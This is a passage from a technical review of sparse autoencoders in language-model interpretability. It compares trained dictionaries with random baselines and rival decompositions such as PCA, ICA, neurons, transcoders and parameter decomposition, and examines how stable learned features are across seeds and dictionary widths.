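where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical direction gives about 54%. The best of 73,728 has a $z$ of about 4.3 and gives 75%. The best of 2,304, one per dimension, has a $z$ of about 3.5 and gives 71%. Most of the benefit comes from being able to choose at all, and having more directions than dimensions adds little. Real latents also apply a threshold, which discards some information, so these percentages are only illustrative.

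*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary that is neither trained nor random. Its 16,000 concepts come from the unembedding matrix of Gemma 3-4B, which converts the model's final activation into scores for the next token. Building the dictionary required no text and did not involve running the model. On sparse probing, it achieved 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. Directions that were not fitted to activations can therefore score well on probing, so good scores are weak evidence that fitting an SAE was what found the concepts.

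### What the controls leave open about superposition

Every comparison uses the same network, so the features it represents don't change. When a baseline ties with a trained SAE, the metric is not sensitive to the part that was frozen, but the tie gives no reason to doubt that the model has sparse features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and examining the gap on each metric separately.

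A large gap between trained and frozen atoms would not confirm superposition either. Giving the frozen atoms the same covariance as the activations, with no further change to the atoms, raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 for BatchTopK. Activations have a covariance even when they contain no sparse features. Some of the remaining advantage of trained atoms could also come from properties that don't depend on sparse features.

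A metric can also separate trained from random atoms too easily. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed from a vision model a feature that one SAE had found, then separately removed the matching feature that another SAE had found, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs from two trained SAEs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting, although those SAEs explained 81% to 89% of the variance.

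That zero was almost inevitable. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 6,144 random atoms has a cosine of about 0.13. Subtracting a vector along such an atom can reproduce at most about 2% of the squared size of the other subtraction. For a nonzero result, later layers would have to turn these two almost unrelated changes into nearly the same output. The test is useful for comparing trained SAEs, but beating a random decoder on it is very easy.

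Another of Li's controls tests sparsity more directly. He trained SAEs on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations, a kind of null that randomized networks do not provide. For one layer of DINOv2, SAEs with 3,072 latents used an average of 76 at a time on real activations and left 4.5% of the variance unexplained. With the same training settings, they used 376 on the Gaussian data and left 7.4% unexplained. The real activations were easier to describe sparsely, and covariance can't explain the difference. This supports the sparsity claim against one alternative, though activations that form clusters or lie along curves might also be easier to describe sparsely than the Gaussian data. The result doesn't show that the model has more features than its 768 dimensions, because Li chose the number of latents.

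## Rival decompositions of the same network

To find out whether a quite different description would fit the trained network just as well as an SAE's, researchers have to describe the same network with a method that makes other assumptions and compare the results. Tests with randomized networks and random dictionaries don't answer this question, because they only measure how an SAE scores when the network or the dictionary is random.

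Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. They argue that networks don't split naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. The choice of parts is therefore a hypothesis about the network, and a dictionary of sparse directions is only one possible choice.

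### How the measure can decide the contest

When a method without an assumption does worse than one with it, the result supports the assumption only if the measure doesn't itself reward it. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, does well on reconstruction error but badly on sparsity. It finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. No other set of $k$ fixed directions reconstructs the activations with a smaller squared error than its first $k$, and all $d$ together reconstruct them exactly. But almost every activation has a nonzero component along every direction.

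| Held equal | Measure | Outcome, whatever the activations look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $d$ parts in total | Reconstruction error | PCA reaches zero, so nothing can beat it |
| The same $k$ directions for every input | Reconstruction error | PCA wins |
| Nothing | L0 | The SAE wins, because the experimenter sets its L0 |
| $k$ active parts per input | Error on the training data | A wide enough dictionary wins |

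A fairer match could hold the description length equal, meaning the number of bits needed to write an activation down. Suppose an SAE has 24,576 latents for 768 dimensions and uses 64 of them on each input. Naming the active ones takes

$$\log_2\binom{24576}{64} \approx 637 \text{ bits},$$

whereas naming 64 of 768 principal components takes about 314. Let each strength cost 4 bits, plus one for the sign in PCA, since SAE strengths are never negative. The SAE then needs about 893 bits, and PCA can use 96 components for the same price. (This leaves out the cost of the dictionary itself, which is also larger for the SAE.)

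Compute and effort matter too, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example from text classification, where classifiers built on SAE latents did well on Gemma against classifiers that read only the last token's activation. In another study, the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank once the researchers added ordinary classifiers that pool the activations of all tokens.

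The usual scores also favour some decompositions over others. Sparse probing gives higher scores to methods that concentrate a property in a few coordinates, and auto-interpretability gives higher scores to parts that respond to a single token. Better candidates for a neutral score are how much worse the model's predictions get when a reconstruction replaces the activation, and how large an edit is needed to change the model's behaviour.

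### Principal components and clusters

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents had better auto-interpretability scores than principal components and their other baselines. The latents' higher scores can't support overcompleteness, because dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as wide ones.

Cunningham and colleagues' editing test is more informative because it measured the total size of the edits needed to change a prediction, as well as their number. Counting edits favours any code in which few parts differ between two sentences, whereas total size doesn't depend directly on how many parts share the change. The sparse dictionaries got closer to the intended predictions than PCA did for edits of the same size. This is evidence that the sparse directions are better suited to the model's computation, although it comes from a single task.

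*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares methods on nine language models. It sets aside the first principal component and gives every method 64 coefficients per activation. Fixed PCA always uses the next 64 components, while adaptive PCA picks the 64 with the largest values on each input. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | TopK SAE |
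| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

*(Share of variance left unexplained; lower is better.)*

Across the nine models, adaptive PCA closes between 23% and 57% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE. That part of the SAE's lead comes from choosing different parts for different inputs, which any method could be allowed to do. The rest of the lead is still large. If GPT-2's SAE had the width assumed above, PCA would get 96 coefficients instead of 64 at equal description length. On noise with the same variance in every direction, the extra coefficients would lower the unexplained share of the variance from 61% to 50%. A similar improvement on GPT-2's activations would leave PCA well behind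 the SAE.

PCA uses only the variances of the activations and the correlations between their entries, so its poorer results suggest that the activations have further structure. Li's Gaussian control for DINOv2 also suggested this. Neither result shows that the extra structure consists of single directions.

Clustering drops a different assumption, linearity. A method such as k-means reconstructs each activation as the nearest of $N$ centres, so its L0 is 1 and it never adds centres together. A fair comparison with an SAE is close to impossible, because k-means with 24,576 clusters describes an activation in about 15 bits, while the SAE above uses 893. Using as many bits with k-means would take $2^{893}$ clusters.

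If 20 yes-or-no features vary independently, a dictionary needs 20 atoms, but clustering needs about a million centres, one for each combination. If an SAE outperformed clustering, that would therefore support the claim that activations are sums of reusable parts. It would not be evidence for superposition in particular, because PCA also writes activations as sums. Clustering is a more serious rival on narrow data, such as sentences that differ only in the day of the week, where seven centres may be enough.

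### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) comes closest to an SAE without the extra width. It first rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. It then looks for the rotation $W$ that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible:

$$\max_{WW^\top=I}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} G\big((Wz)_j\big)\Big],$$

where $z$ is a rescaled activation and $G$ is a function that scores departures from a Gaussian. A sparse feature is strongly non-Gaussian, because it is zero most of the time and occasionally large. A direction that mixes many independent features looks more Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. ICA therefore drops overcompleteness, since it returns at most $d$ directions, but it keeps linearity and something close to sparsity.

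ICA was the strongest alternative to SAEs in 2023, matching their auto-interpretability in one of the later layers. Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to only about 4 million residual-stream activations, which put it at a disadvantage. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, blame the standard software for much of ICA's poor reputation. On GPT-2 small, ordinary fitting converged in only 2 of 12 layers. The number rose to 10 when they scaled every activation to the same length and accepted a fit once at least 95% of its components had settled.

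They then compared ICA with public SAEs on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. ICA was competitive with the SAEs on sparse probing and consistently better than PCA. The comparison with PCA is cleaner than most because both methods describe activations with at most $d$ directions and differ mainly in how they choose them. Choosing non-Gaussian directions helped, but adding thousands more directions, as the SAEs do, seems to have helped little. The result supports something like sparsity, though sparse probing is a score that favours it, and gives no support to overcompleteness.

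ICA also beat the SAEs on targeted probe perturbation when the experimenters removed a small or medium number of components. This result is weaker evidence, because the same test was uninformative about feature recovery on Chanin's synthetic data at its usual setting of 10 latents.

Liu and Han report that many ICA directions resemble SAE atoms, but others don't closely match any single atom. ICA components also tend to be active across a range of related tokens, while SAE latents respond to more specific ones. ICA may be merging distinct features, or the SAE may be splitting single features, and the comparison doesn't establish which.

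### Neurons

Neurons are a rival decomposition that requires no training, but the earlier evidence favoured SAE latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier work in which SAE latents had much better auto-interpretability scores than neurons, even when only the most active neurons in a layer were counted. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Marks and colleagues in which about 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

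Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated this contest on Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example. They ranked all the candidate parts by their estimated influence on that preference, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. If $m$ is the size of the preference, the score of a set of parts $C$ is

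$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every part averaged out. A second score checks that averaging out only the parts in $C$ destroys the preference.

The SAEs' advantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed which neurons they tested and how they ranked them. Earlier work had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as its "neurons". They instead used the values just after the nonlinearity, before the layer's last matrix mixes them together, which made the sets of parts about 100 times smaller. When they also replaced the method for estimating influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, on a par with SAEs trained on the MLP's output.

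In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. From 257 neurons that influenced the answer to the question about Dallas, the team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could flip the top answer from the capital to the state. The neurons have a functional role here, although people selected and grouped them by hand.

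Counting parts favours sparse methods, so a tie on this measure is a good result for neurons. It is less damaging to superposition than it may seem. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but it writes to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If $h_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the direction it writes, the layer's output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{14336} h_i\,w_i .$$

This is already a sum over more directions than dimensions. The model's weights supply the dictionary, so nobody has to learn one. The tie suggests that, for these tasks, features are not in superposition among the neurons, though they may still overlap in the residual stream.

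### When the true object is a circle

PCA, ICA and neurons all use single directions as their parts. Another rival decomposition also adds its parts together, but allows each part to be a curved object. Suppose a network stores an angle $\theta$, such as the position in the week, as the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ in a plane. This is one feature with two dimensions.

An SAE has at least two ways to describe the circle. Two opposite atoms per axis reconstruct every point exactly, as they do for any data. The SAE can also place $n$ atoms evenly around the circle and activate only the nearest. If the angle between the point and that atom is $\delta$, the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. Averaged over the circle, the unexplained share is

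$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right).$$

| Atoms around the circle | Variance explained at L0 = 1 | Cosine between neighbouring atoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 82% | 0.00 |
| 7 | 94% | 0.62 |
| 12 | 98% | 0.87 |
| 30 | 99.6% | 0.98 |

If the data contain only seven points evenly spaced on a circle, one for each day of the week, an SAE with seven latents reconstructs them perfectly. Each latent has a simple description, such as "Wednesday", and only one is active at a time. A researcher would find seven sparse features with overlapping directions in two dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis describes. But a single circular feature describes the same activations equally well. No score based on reconstruction, sparsity or interpretability can distinguish between the two descriptions, so the SAE's success doesn't show that the features are single directions.

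*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* studies such cases more generally, using "manifold" for a smooth curved object of low dimension. Its model writes an activation as

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ contains the few objects present and $m_i$ is a position on object $i$. If each object is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual sum of directions. Sums and sparsity survive in the general version. So can overcompleteness, because the objects may need more dimensions in total than the network has. The model drops only the part of the linearity claim that gives each feature one direction.

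The paper tests TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 48 artificial objects in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs came closest to giving each object its own small group of atoms when about four latents were active. Unrelated objects shared atoms when fewer latents were active, and many redundant atoms responded to the same point when more were active.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper considers only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a concept, such as the days of the week, than the concept has dimensions. Most latents responded to one stretch of a curve and overlapped with their neighbours. But for calendar years, some latents were active every ten years, on years with the same last digit. These latents fit the idea of patches on a curve less well, because each responds at many separate points. They could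 be ordinary features for digits.

Interventions offer the best chance of telling whether a model represents the days of the week as a circle or as seven separate directions. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in two-dimensional subspaces, and replacing the contents of these subspaces changed the model's answers on two tasks built from sentence templates. This shows that the model uses the subspaces, but not that it uses the angle as a single variable. Shi and colleagues add that correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when a network compresses them into a layer.

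*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* moves activations gradually from one value of a concept to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and finds that the model's outputs change smoothly. A model with a separate direction for each day would also produce this result, with "Wednesday" fading as "Thursday" grows. Distant values would make a sharper test. Halfway along a curve from 1990 to 2000, a model that uses the curve should answer 1995, while a model that uses a separate direction for each year should split its answers between 1990 and 2000.

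### Replacing a layer's computation

Transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse latents, keep the assumptions of linearity, sparsity and overcompleteness. They drop the assumption that the latents account for the whole representation, because they can leave out anything in the input that the layer doesn't use.

Their attraction is that connections between layers become easy to calculate. If latent $i$ has strength $c_i$ and writes direction $v_i$, and a latent in a later layer reads direction $u$, then the direct contribution of one to the other is

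$$c_i\,(v_i\cdot u).$$

The second factor, $v_i\cdot u$, depends only on the weights. With SAEs, the connection passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so it changes with the input. Shi and colleagues caution that $v_i\cdot u$ is a property of the transcoder and describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates it well.

Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs that had the same number of latents and the same number active. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds an ordinary linear map from the layer's input to its output:

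$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x+b_2 .$$

| Model (active latents) | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M (32) | Interpretability | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M (32) | Loss increase | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M (64) | Loss increase | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 2B (32) | Interpretability | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
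| Gemma 2 2B (32) | Loss increase | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

*(Interpretability is how accurately a language model judged, from a description, whether a latent was active. Loss increase is the damage to the model's predictions after the substitution.)*

The plain transcoder was easier to interpret than the SAE but did more damage, especially with 64 active latents rather than 32. Adding latents should not make a good fit worse, so training noise probably explains some of these differences. Earlier rankings also conflict. Shi and colleagues report that Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while the Gemma Scope team found them worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both teams mention uneven tuning as a possible reason.

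None of this tests sparsity or overcompleteness, because both methods assume them. The skip connection is more relevant to the hypothesis. If part of a layer's work is easier to describe as a dense linear map, sparse features don't account for all of that work, which counts against completeness. The skip connection also means that using the same number of active latents doesn't make the comparison equal. In Pythia-160M it adds only about 1% to the number of parameters, but it acts on every input and its output can vary in all 768 dimensions.

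Curved objects cause problems here too. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which transcoders spanning several layers learned a separate latent for each sum a model could compute, like entries in a lookup table. The researchers suggested describing the same computation with a few linear maps, each active on some inputs.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition leaves activations aside and divides the trained weights. In its simplest form, it writes a weight matrix as

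$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top ,$$

so that component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The components have to add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter on any one input. This does without linearity, sparsity and overcompleteness as claims about activations. Sums and sparsity return as assumptions about weights, and the functional role becomes the main target, because a component counts only if removing it changes what the network does.

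Shi and colleagues trace three versions of parameter decomposition. In 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used gradients to estimate which components matter for a given input. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some that stored features in superposition. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) restricted each component to a single matrix, as in the formula above, and used a small trained network to give each one an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplied each component by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and required the output to stay the same. SPD took less compute and was less sensitive to settings, but it splits a mechanism that spans several layers into separate pieces that someone has to group.

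Random numbers rarely produce the most harmful combination, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduced a successor, VPD, that searches for harmful combinations during training. VPD also adds a loss term that favours simpler computations. Earlier versions had focused mainly on toy models, but VPD decomposed a whole language model with four layers and about 67 million parameters.

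Most relevant here, Shi and colleagues report that the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied eightfold. For transcoders trained on the same model, the number of latents in use followed the size of the dictionary. Overcompleteness is a claim about the number of features, so a count that depends little on the experimenter's settings is much better evidence than one that follows them.

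The number of components in use is not obviously large. If the model has the usual proportions, its 28 million non-embedding parameters correspond to 768 dimensions and 24 weight matrices, so each matrix has fewer than 300 components in use on average. This is not a count of features, since one component can serve many features, and the loss term for simplicity may lower the number. Still, the number is not evidence that this model computes with more parts than dimensions.

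After 320 steps of searching, certain ways of removing the decomposition's supposedly unimportant components still changed the model's output drastically. The decomposition also assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights, and Shi and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned this.

### How to read a tie

A tie matters for the claims that the rival does without, and only if the measure could have separated the two methods.

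| Rival | Claims it does without | What a fair tie would put in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | Sparsity, overcompleteness | That activations have structure beyond their correlations |
| ICA | Overcompleteness | That more than $d$ directions are needed |
| Neurons | Overcompleteness within the layer | That the layer's neurons share features |
| Clustering | Linearity | That activations are sums of reusable parts |
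| Curved objects | One direction per feature | That an SAE's atoms are the model's features |
| Transcoders | Completeness of the representation | That everything in the activation matters to the layer |
| Parameter decomposition | Linearity, sparsity and overcompleteness of activations | That activations are the right thing to divide |

A rival decomposition may tie only because the measure is too coarse to detect a difference, so a comparison should include a frozen baseline that ought to score worse. If that baseline also ties, the result is not evidence for or against the rival.

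SAEs also fall short of the true features on data where the hypothesis holds, so they may fail to beat a rival for reasons unrelated to the network. Suppose an SAE would beat ICA with probability 0.6 if the model used more than $d$ features, and 0.3 if it didn't. Starting from even odds, a failure to win would lower the probability that the model uses more than $d$ features from 0.50 to 0.36, and a win would raise it to 0.67, so either result would be weak evidence.

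A more specific weakness of the tie between ICA and SAEs on sparse probing is the small number of properties tested. One of the larger probing benchmarks that Shi and colleagues describe has 113 datasets, while the activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. Even if the model represented a million features, the 113 tested properties could all have perpendicular directions, and ICA could find all of them. A test of overcompleteness needs more independently varying properties than the network's $d$ dimensions, so that a method limited to $d$ directions has to miss some.

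## Agreement between separately trained dictionaries

Regnault rejected mercury thermometers because two of them could give different readings at the same temperature, and researchers can test SAEs for the same kind of inconsistency. If a network's activations are sums of particular directions, SAEs trained with different initial random weights, widths or text should find many of the same directions. Researchers can run this test on any language model because it doesn't require a list of the model's true features.

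Studies usually count two atoms as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is lenient, but it is far above what chance alone would produce. With 131,072 random atoms in 3,072 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.08. Most studies also pair the atoms one to one, so that a single atom can't match several.

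### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. The paper counted a latent as shared if matching by atoms and matching by encoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a wider SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

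With nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no partner in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had descriptions that scored well. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest latent in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. On average, though, shared latents had better descriptions.

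Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up activations, not a universal list of the model's features. Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from dictionaries of different widths. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), Leask and colleagues showed that latents change with width and that latents from one dictionary can be merged into another, and argued that latents are therefore not "canonical" units of analysis.

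Agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds depends heavily on their width. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares such dictionaries for Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector.

| Activations | Latents | Matched in another seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 75% |
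| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 131,072 | 30% |

The last two rows use the stricter rule that also compares encoders, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Paulo and Belrose found the same decline when they changed only the width, and they write that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. But as the share of matches falls, their number grows, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 for the Gemini embeddings. This could mean that there are a great many real atoms, and that each wide dictionary contains the common ones and a different selection of the rare ones.

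### Which latents fail to reappear

The GPT-2 figure comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 SAEs on one layer. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and relatively few fell in between.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which gave the unstable group more activations in total. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

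With longer training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

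All four rows describe the same layer of the same network, but the stable share ranges from 52% to 81% depending on the SAE. The stable share therefore can't be an estimate of how many of the network's features are real. The most stable SAE also has the worst reconstruction.

Instability isn't strong evidence against superposition either, because real features can be unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries agreed better on the plane than on the individual directions within it.

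They think something similar happens in GPT-2, where the unstable atoms from one seed span a subspace that closely approximates the unstable atoms from other seeds. This is less striking than it sounds because the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the dimension of the whole space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical atom.

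*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that SAEs need far less data to reconstruct well than to agree on features. It compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was fairly close to the reference's, but only 2% of latents passed a strict match on both encoder and decoder. At 50 million, reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's, but only 29% of latents matched. The paper also proves that the two dictionaries converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same features. It therefore can't show that there is one correct set of features.

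*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. That would help, as long as the SAEs weren't selected for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and was much more stable. This may be a good way to make a tool, but the SAE's stability can no longer serve as a test, because the experimenters selected for it.

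### A theory that predicts agreement

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* tries to turn the superposition hypothesis into a theory from which one can derive how much dictionaries should agree. It starts from the postulate described earlier, that every activation equals $Az$, where $z$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries and $A$ has $M$ columns of length one, called atoms. It also requires a constant $\gamma>0$ such that

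$$\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$$

for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two codes with $K$ entries each differ in at most $2K$ places, so this condition ensures that no two codes produce the same activation.

The first theorem concerns alternative dictionaries that reproduce every activation exactly and meet the same kind of condition. None of them can reproduce the activations with fewer than $K$ atoms per input. An alternative with fewer than $M$ atoms must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs. An alternative with exactly $M$ atoms and at most $K$ per input must be the original dictionary, apart from the order of its atoms.

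The case $K=1$ shows where the factor of two comes from. Every activation then lies along one of $M$ lines. A single atom can cover only one line, so with fewer than $M$ atoms, representing at least one line takes two atoms. The proof for larger $K$ is much harder, but the result is the same.

The theorem also assumes that feature strengths vary enough. For every set of $K$ atoms, the combinations of strengths that occur must not all fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. The earlier example of three atoms for two features violates this assumption because each feature had a strength of 0 or 1. All activations therefore lay on three lines, and a dictionary with three atoms needed only one atom per input instead of two.

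If the strengths vary continuously, the third atom no longer lowers the number of atoms needed when both features are present, but it can still lower the L1 penalty. For the activation $(1, 0.5)$, the total activity is 1.5 with the two axes and about 1.21 with the diagonal atom and the first axis. The theorem excludes this dictionary because its three atoms are linearly dependent, which violates the condition on $\gamma$. But SAE training doesn't enforce that condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out a trained SAE that contains two atoms and their combination.

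### From atoms to predictions

Nobody knows $M$ for a language model, and it is probably larger than any dictionary. The second theorem therefore covers dictionaries with only $m<M$ atoms. Sort the true atoms by how often they are active, let $p_i$ be the frequency of atom $i$, and let

$$T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

be the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit. The dictionary then contains a close match for every atom with

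$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The reason is that a dictionary could always keep the $m$ most common atoms, which would limit its error to a multiple of $T(m)$. A dictionary that lacks a much more common atom has a larger error than this, so it can't be close to the best. The theorem assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, that the number of active latents matches $K$, and that no two atoms always occur together.

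The paper calls this the recovery principle and derives three predictions from it:

1. Many atoms in a small dictionary should have matches in all larger ones.
2. Dictionaries trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary should contain latents for both general features and their special cases. (The paper proves a separate theorem for this, since a special case never occurs without the general feature.)

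The third prediction conflicts with the usual observation that general latents split into specific ones as dictionaries grow. Under the theory, this splitting happens because the dictionaries are still too small or too sparse.

To test the predictions, the team trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million text embeddings. The embeddings came from Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and NVIDIA's Llama-based Nemotron (4,096 dimensions). They called an atom persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

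| Latents | Persistent atoms, Gemini | Persistent atoms, Nemotron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

The paper's summary highlights the share of about 70% at 4,096 latents. When the team compared latents by when they were active instead of by the direction of their atoms, the shares were 60% and 66%. Some of the persistence depends on the sparsity setting, since the narrower dictionaries had fewer active latents than the widest. When the 4,096-latent SAEs had 128 active latents, as the widest ones did, the shares were 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

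The row with 32,768 latents matters more for superposition than the row with 4,096, because it is better evidence for overcompleteness. In the larger row, persistent atoms outnumber dimensions by five to one for Gemini and three to one for Nemotron. Opposite pairs of atoms along perpendicular axes could explain a ratio of at most two to one. In the row with 4,096 latents, both models have more dimensions than persistent atoms, so perpendicular directions could account for all the atoms.

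To test the second prediction, the team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had matches in a dictionary trained on a different collection. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. However, eight of the ten pairs of collections had at least one dataset in common.

PCA is also a weak baseline for this measure. If the activations vary almost equally along two principal components, a small change in the data can rotate both components by 45 degrees within their plane, about the largest rotation that still counts as a match. PCA could therefore fail this test even when the two collections have nearly the same covariance. ICA would be a fairer baseline because it differs from an SAE mainly in not being overcomplete.

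The third test used labelled hierarchies, such as words that start with "a" and words that start with "ab", countries and their continents, and the biological classification of species. For each label, the team picked the latent that detected it best on half the data and scored that latent on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

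One sequence fits the theory particularly well. In the dictionary with 512 latents, the latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% of them, as if the general feature had been lost, but with 131,072 the figure was 95%. The drop disappeared when the team gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so the sparsity setting may have caused it. The rise in average scores is also weaker evidence than the first two results. A wider dictionary has more latents to choose from, so the best detector for a given label will usually improve even if none of the latents is an atom.

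### How risky were the predictions?

These predictions could have failed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that thousands of atoms from a small dictionary reappeared in every larger one. Few would have done so if latents simply became more specific as dictionaries grew, so the result is evidence against that view.

The theorem itself took less risk than the experiment suggests, because it doesn't say how many atoms should persist. Suppose the frequency of the $i$th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the theorem guarantees a match only for atoms with

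$$i\le\sqrt{m/C}.$$

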